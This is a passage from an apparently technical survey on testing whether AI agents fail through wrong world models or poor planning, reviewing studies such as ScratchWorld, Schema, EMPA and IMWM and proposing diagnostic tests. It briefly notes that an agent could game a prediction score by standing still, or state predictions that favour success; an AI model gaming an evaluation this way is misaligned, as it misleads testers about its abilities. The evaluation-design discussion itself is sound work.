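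Testers can supply the true rules as text or as a simulator that the agent can run. The choice matters for language models because they can read a rule and still get its consequences wrong.

*SCRATCHWORLD* (Lin, 2026) tested this with projects written in Scratch, a visual programming language for beginners. In one example, the player moves a basket to catch apples. Pressing the right arrow moves the basket 40 units, but a basket at x = 208 stops at the edge of the stage, x = 240. There it touches an apple, so the apple disappears, a hidden score goes up and a penguin changes costume.

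This key press changes six of the 496 values that make up the game's state, so a prediction that nothing changes would be 98.8% correct. Lin gives credit only for changed values whose new value the model predicts correctly. The score combines the share of predicted changes that are right with the share of real changes that the model predicted correctly.

Seven language models first made predictions from the current state and the action, without seeing the program, and scored between 0% and 30.0%. When Lin showed them the full program, every model improved, by 22.3 to 51.7 percentage points, and the scores ranged from 41.9% to 55.4%. The ranking also changed, with GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, moving from third place to first. But this comparison uses only 17 test items, so the rankings are uncertain.

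The models lacked the rules in the first condition, but they still made many mistakes in the second. Running the program gives a score of 100%. So if a language model reads the rules of the door world and still fails at Goal B, we can't conclude that it plans badly, because it may have mispredicted what one of its actions would do. ScratchWorld's comparison doesn't involve planning, so it can't show how often such mistakes happen when a model pursues a goal.

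A simulator removes these errors, but it can give the agent too much help. *Latent World Models Should Plan with Distances Along the Latent Manifold* (2026) copies the current state of the real environment into a second simulator and tries out each candidate plan there. In an AutumnBench world, such a copy would include the hidden variables, so an agent could use it to find the treasures in the treasure hunt, whose locations can't be worked out from the rules alone. If the copy also used the same random numbers as the real world, the agent could foresee chance events.

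*EMPIRIC* (2026), a study of robot planning, gives one of its agents, based on Claude Opus 5, the true mechanisms and their parameters, but not the current state. The agent has to estimate the state from its observations and control the robot itself.

### When the model can't be taken out of the agent

To combine an agent's own model with a strong search, testers need a model that another program can use. This is easy if the model is itself a program. *Code World Models for General Game Playing* (Murphy, 2025) describes a method in which a language model turns a game's written rules and some recorded games into Python code, and Monte Carlo tree search uses that code to plan.

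*When a Verified World Model Still Loses* (Aguilar Martín, 2026) used the same approach for Connect Four. A search using the program the language model had written beat the same model choosing its moves directly, 29 games to 1. The language model evidently understood the game well enough to write down how it works, but was bad at using that knowledge to choose moves.

Most language models don't write their rules down unless asked. Testers could instead ask the model to predict the result of every action that the search considers. In the door world, finding the shortest plan for Goal B would take up to 990 predictions. A model that was right 99% of the time would get about ten of them wrong, and one false shortcut could lead the search to a wrong plan. Many AutumnBench worlds would need far more predictions.

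Planning skill and model accuracy can't be measured separately in a person, or in an agent that has learned which action to take without learning separately what each action does. Testers might still infer some of the dynamics from the agent's choices, as in the betting method Richens and colleagues used in their proof, but that requires a huge number of goals.

In these cases, testers can fill only the left column of the table. For example, they can compare people who have only explored a world with people who have also read its rules. This shows how much the rules help someone with ordinary planning skills, but not how accurate the person's own model was.

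A model that testers can separate from its agent may still work well only with its own planner. *What model does MuZero learn?* (He, Moerland and colleagues, 2023) studied this in three games: Cart Pole, Lunar Lander and Breakout. MuZero's model doesn't predict the screen, so the researchers compared its predictions of future rewards with the real rewards. The predictions were less accurate for policies that differed more from the one that had produced the training data.

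These errors limit how much planning with the model can improve on what MuZero already does. A second network partly reduces this problem by guiding MuZero's search toward moves that have worked before, for which the model is more accurate. Testers who replace an agent's planner with a wider search may therefore be testing the model in situations the agent would never have considered.

### What happens when researchers replace one part

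Researchers have filled some cells in this table before. *On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning* (2020) varied whether MuZero used a learned model or the real simulator, how many positions it searched, how deeply and by which method.

The more recent *IMWM* (Gao, Han and colleagues, 2026) comes close to the full design. It tests planners that control simulated objects from camera images. In Two-Room, the agent must go through a doorway to a goal in the next room. In Cube, it must push a block to a target. The standard planner tries 300 random action sequences, keeps the 30 that its model rates best, samples 300 more like them, and repeats this 30 times. The improved version starts from an action sequence that worked in a similar recorded demonstration and favours actions that resemble demonstrations.

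| Task | Learned model, standard search | True dynamics, standard search | Learned model, improved search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-Room | 87.7% | 85.5% | 99.2% |
| Cube | 66.2% | 76.8% | 94.7% |

The true dynamics helped in Cube but not in Two-Room. The small drop in Two-Room was about one standard error, so it could easily be chance. The improved search helped much more in both tasks, even with the imperfect model.

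Gao and colleagues also looked at why the version with the true dynamics failed. In 127 of its 139 failures in Cube, neither of the two searches they recorded contained an action sequence that would have reached the goal, so even with perfect predictions, the planner had no successful plan to select in those searches.

However, the demonstrations also showed the improved search how to do the task. Giving the standard search more attempts would have been a cleaner test of search alone. The study also lacks results for the improved search with the true dynamics, so we can't tell whether the two improvements overlap.

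A planner can also fail because it measures progress badly. *The Objective Is the Bottleneck* (2026) examined a planner that used a learned model and reached 94.0% of goals 25 steps away in Two-Room, but only 26.0% of goals 100 steps away. The paper attributed this gap to how the planner judged which predicted states were closest to the goal, and concluded that the gap could be closed without improving the model.

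The same thing could happen with subgrid goals. In the door world, a search that ranks states by how many cells match the goal would put the starting position above the state with the block at (3,4), even though that state is one move from Goal B. Before calling a planner "strong", testers therefore have to check both how it searches and how it compares unfinished plans.

In Aguilar Martín's main experiment, two players of a small strategy game used the same search to plan, but one player's model lacked a tiebreak rule. That player won 40.4% of its games, counting draws as half a win, compared with 49.5% when both players had the true rules. The difference must come from the model, because everything else was the same.

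The faulty model would have done very well on an ordinary test of its predictions. It passed every check on a sample of random games and was at least 98% accurate in the positions that the search visited. But the missing rule decides about half of the games between competent players, compared with only 2.5% of random games.

### Removing parts of an agent: Schema

In Schema, Zeng and colleagues removed parts of an agent to see how much worse it did, instead of giving it perfect parts.

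Schema is software that helps a language model learn an unfamiliar game by writing a program that predicts the result of each action. Schema can check the program against every result seen so far, a step called certification. It can also use the program to search for a plan without using up moves in the real game. When the agent carries out a plan, Schema compares each result with the program's prediction and stops at the first mismatch.

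Zeng and colleagues tested five versions with Claude Opus 4.8 on the ten public ARC-AGI-3 games that take people the most actions. The games have 75 levels in total, and the agent could take up to 2,000 actions per game.

| Version | Score | Loss in points |
|---|---|---|
| Full Schema | 72.9% | – |
| No checks against past results | 62.3% | 10.6 |
| No planning tools | 59.2% | 13.7 |
| Prose notes instead of a program | 58.8% | 14.1 |
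| No check after each action | 52.4% | 20.5 |

The parts of the agent depend on one another, so 13.7 points can't be attributed to planning and the rest to the model. The planning tools search the program, and the check after each action uses the program's predictions. An agent without planning tools also takes different actions and sees different results, so it may write a different program.

The symbol-changing level of LS20, described earlier, gives a clearer comparison. Without the planning tools, the agent took 233 actions there, rather than the 65 it took with them, even though its program had passed all 252 checks on past results. With the tools, the agent's final plan began with a move down and then up, timed to meet a moving marker that changed the symbol to the correct shape.

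Those 252 checks all came from before the agent started the level, so they don't prove the program was right about everything in it. But they make poor planning a much more likely explanation for the extra actions than a bad model. Each version had only one run, so luck may have contributed.

The other comparisons show how an accurate model can become inaccurate. In the game AR25, an agent without certification changed its program to explain something on level 3. The old version had got all 16 recorded results from level 1 right, but the new version got only one right.

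Checking after each action made the biggest difference. On another level of LS20, an agent without these checks believed that it could use the refuelling stations more than once. The first action of a 43-action plan showed that this was false, but the agent carried out the other 42 anyway and ran out of energy. Across the ten games, 58% of the actions taken without these checks came after a result in the same plan had contradicted the program. Such failures are partly due to the model and partly due to not replanning, so they don't fit neatly into either row or column of the table.

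Some of the differences may also be noise. In Zeng and colleagues' main evaluation, the full version of Schema with the same language model averaged 84.8% on these ten games, 11.9 points more than in the comparison above. That gap is bigger than the one between the versions with and without certification. It would take several runs of each version to tell how much of each loss is real.

### Does the agent need an explicit model at all?

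Rodionov asked a similar question and got less clear results. He compared four versions of an agent on the 25 public ARC-AGI-3 games. The textual version describes the game's rules in ordinary language. The executable version also has to keep a working program of the game. The third also receives regular instructions to simplify its program, and the fourth also has tools for checking the program against past observations.

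| Language model and reasoning effort | Textual | Executable | With simplification | With simplification and checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, high | 34.2% | 33.5% | 30.6% | 39.2% |
| GPT-5.4, extra high | 40.7% | 44.7% | 53.1% | 53.7% |
| GPT-5.5, high | 58.9% | 51.2% | 58.4% | 65.6% |
| GPT-5.5, extra high | 72.5% | 69.7% | 73.1% | 74.8% |

Requiring a program raised the score in one of the four settings and lowered it in the other three, in one case by less than a point. The version with checks scored highest in all four settings, but by as little as 0.6 points, and it used about two to three times as many tokens as the textual version, with cheaper tokens given less weight. Using a better language model with more reasoning effort made a much bigger difference than any of these changes.

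Rodionov tested whether an agent benefits from having to maintain a program, not whether it benefits from using code, since his textual agent could still write and run short pieces of code at any time. This may explain why his result seems to conflict with Schema, where replacing the program with prose lowered the score by 14.1 points. In Schema, the planning and checking tools also work on the program, so an agent loses more without it.

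Rodionov ran each version only once per game, so one bad run can lower a version's average considerably. In the game R11L, the version with checks scored 4.8% in its GPT-5.5 run at extra-high effort, but 85.9% with less effort. Scoring 85.9% in both runs would have raised its extra-high average across the 25 games by 3.2 points, more than its lead over the textual version in that setting.

Apart from having different checks from the third version, the fourth also receives templates and has to write its program in a fixed format, either of which could have helped. All 25 games are public and came out before GPT-5.5, so the model might have recognised a game from its training data even though Rodionov hid the games' names and blocked web access. An agent that remembers a game's rules doesn't need to discover them, so a comparison on public games may underestimate how useful an explicit model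 would be in a new game.

### An earlier agent with separate parts

EMPA, the Exploring, Modeling, and Planning Agent, separated planning from modeling before language models could write such programs reliably. *Human-Level Reinforcement Learning through Theory-Based Modeling, Exploration, and Planning* (Tsividis, Loula and colleagues, 2021) compared it with 300 people on 90 simple video games.

EMPA's modelling part searches for the rules that best explain what has happened so far. It writes them in a language designed for video games, such as "this object destroys that one when they touch". The exploring part sets goals that would reveal something new, usually by bringing together two kinds of object that the agent hasn't seen touch. The planning part uses the most probable set of rules to simulate possible futures and breaks goals into smaller ones.

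The agent learned about as efficiently as people did, with an efficiency between a tenth and ten times theirs on 79 of the 90 games. That range is wide, but a standard neural network agent was over a hundred times less efficient than people on 67 games.

Tsividis and colleagues then weakened parts of EMPA. With mostly random exploration, it failed badly at games where the player has to do several things in the right order, such as getting a key before opening a door. Without the planner's methods for finding smaller goals or recognising progress, it couldn't finish even one level of some games. So a good method for learning rules isn't enough if the agent can't find the evidence it needs or use what it has learned.

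These tests weakened exploration and planning but left modelling unchanged. EMPA would be a good candidate for the full two-by-two design, because its learned rules are in a language that can describe the real games. Testers could replace the learned rules with a true description of the game and keep the same planner. This wouldn't test whether EMPA can interpret a screen, because it receives a list of objects, their positions and their collisions.

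EMPA also shows that the row labelled "agent's own model" combines two abilities, finding evidence and learning from it. A model may be wrong because the agent never saw the evidence or because it drew the wrong conclusion from it. The share of rules that an agent triggers while exploring roughly indicates how much of the evidence it saw. Testers could separate the two abilities more directly by giving several agents the same recording of someone else's exploration and comparing the models they learn from it.

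Later agents write their models in more general languages. Ahmed, Irie and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Abstractions for Hierarchical Planning in Program-Synthesis Agents*, note that EMPA was slow and that its language could describe only collisions between pairs of objects. Their agent, TheoryCoder-2, writes its model in Python. On a few simple mazes and Sokoban puzzles, every agent they compared succeeded, and the one that used the fewest resources was a language model that chose its moves without an executable model. These goals are too easy to show whether a better model or planner would help.

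### Cheaper ways to tell the difference

The full design requires a simulator, a good search program and a model that testers can extract. Several other tests need less, and each rules out different explanations for a success or failure.

The quickest method is to check whether the agent needs its model. *Latent Video Prediction for World Modeling* (2026) replaced a robot planner's trained model with an untrained one and left everything else the same. In one test of closing a door, successes fell from 28 out of 30 to none. In another, with a different model and clearer images, they fell only from 28 to 27. The planner evidently didn't need a good model in the second test, so its success there doesn't show how well the model had learned. This check works only if testers can replace the model.

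Testers can ask the agent a prediction question about the same world, as Warrier and colleagues' AutumnBench already does with its masked-frame tasks. A wrong answer can't be due to poor planning, but the question and the goal may depend on different rules. Testers could fix this by showing the agent a plan that reaches the goal and asking what the plan would do, without saying that it is a solution. An agent that correctly predicts where the plan for Goal B leads but can't come up with such a plan itself probably has a planning problem.

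Prediction questions can easily miss rare rules. If a rule matters in a fraction r of random games, the chance that N random games all miss it is (1 − r)^N. Aguilar Martín's tiebreak rule has r = 2.5%, so 20 random games would miss it 60% of the time, and 100 would miss it 8% of the time. If a rule matters in one game in a thousand, 100 games would miss it 90% of the time.

It is better to take the questions from situations a competent player would reach. In another of Aguilar Martín's games, a faulty model passed a check on 2,000 random games with no errors. When he replaced one of those games with one played by a reliable planner, the check found four errors. Even then, average accuracy can be a misleading guide to how well a model plans. *AnyGoal* reports that some models whose prediction errors stayed stable in new conditions still planned poorly, while others remained competitive even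 though their predictions got worse.

Recording what the agent expects before each action tests its predictions in the situations where it uses them, and usually narrows down what went wrong.

| Were the predictions right? | Did the agent reach the goal? | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | It knew the rules it needed |
| Yes | No | It planned badly or misread the goal |
| No | Yes | It was lucky, or learned from its mistakes |
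| No | No | Its model was wrong, though its planner may have been too |

Testers should score only the cells that change or that the agent expects to change. Otherwise, an agent could score well by standing still and predicting that nothing will happen. The score also doesn't measure the model's accuracy in states that the agent never visits. If an agent ignores the switch and stays in the left half of the door world, all its predictions may be right even though its model is missing the most important rule.

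Asking for predictions can also change what the agent does. It may notice a mistake it would otherwise have missed, which improves its score but makes the test less like the original. A language model's stated prediction may also have little to do with how it chose the action. Since the model has already seen the target, it may predict what would help it succeed.

Setting many goals in each world makes a lucky success less important, and carefully chosen goals can help separate errors in the agent's model from errors in its planning. In the door world, moving the block from its starting position to (1,4) takes five actions and doesn't involve the switch. Moving it to the doorway at (2,2) also takes five actions, but one of them is a click on the switch. An agent that reliably reaches (1,4) but not (2,2) probably doesn't know about the switch. If it reaches both but fails at (4,4), which takes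 nine actions and uses the same rules, it probably has trouble with longer plans.

The comparison isn't perfect, because it may be harder to plan a route that uses the switch, even when the agent knows about the switch. The agent may also learn from earlier goals and do better on later ones. If the agent is a computer program, testers can avoid this by starting each goal from a copy of the agent saved at the end of exploration. People can't forget what they have just learned, so different people would have to attempt different goals.

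Testers could include impossible goals. For example, they could disconnect the switch in half the door worlds and ask each agent, after it has explored, whether it can reach Goal B. An agent that says yes when the switch is disconnected probably believes in a route that doesn't exist. One that says no when the switch works has probably missed it. The agent doesn't have to carry out a plan, so it can't fail through a careless click or succeed by pressing keys at random until the pattern appears.

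An agent can still guess whether a goal is possible. If half the goals are possible, an agent that always gives the same answer will be right half the time, so testers need several goals and should report mistakes on possible and impossible goals separately. AutumnBench gives an agent that quits a score of 0, which makes sense when every goal is possible, but in this test an agent that correctly quits on an impossible goal would also score 0.

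Showing that a goal is impossible can also be harder than reaching a possible one. With the switch disconnected, the block can reach only ten positions in the door world, so a program needs to simulate only 300 actions to be sure that none leads to Goal B. In a larger world, the program may run out of time before it has checked every action. Schema's search tool reports whether it has checked every state it can reach or has hit its limit, and only the first result means that the goal is impossible according to the model. The model could still lack a switch that the agent hasn't found, so testers could ask for a probability instead of a yes or no.
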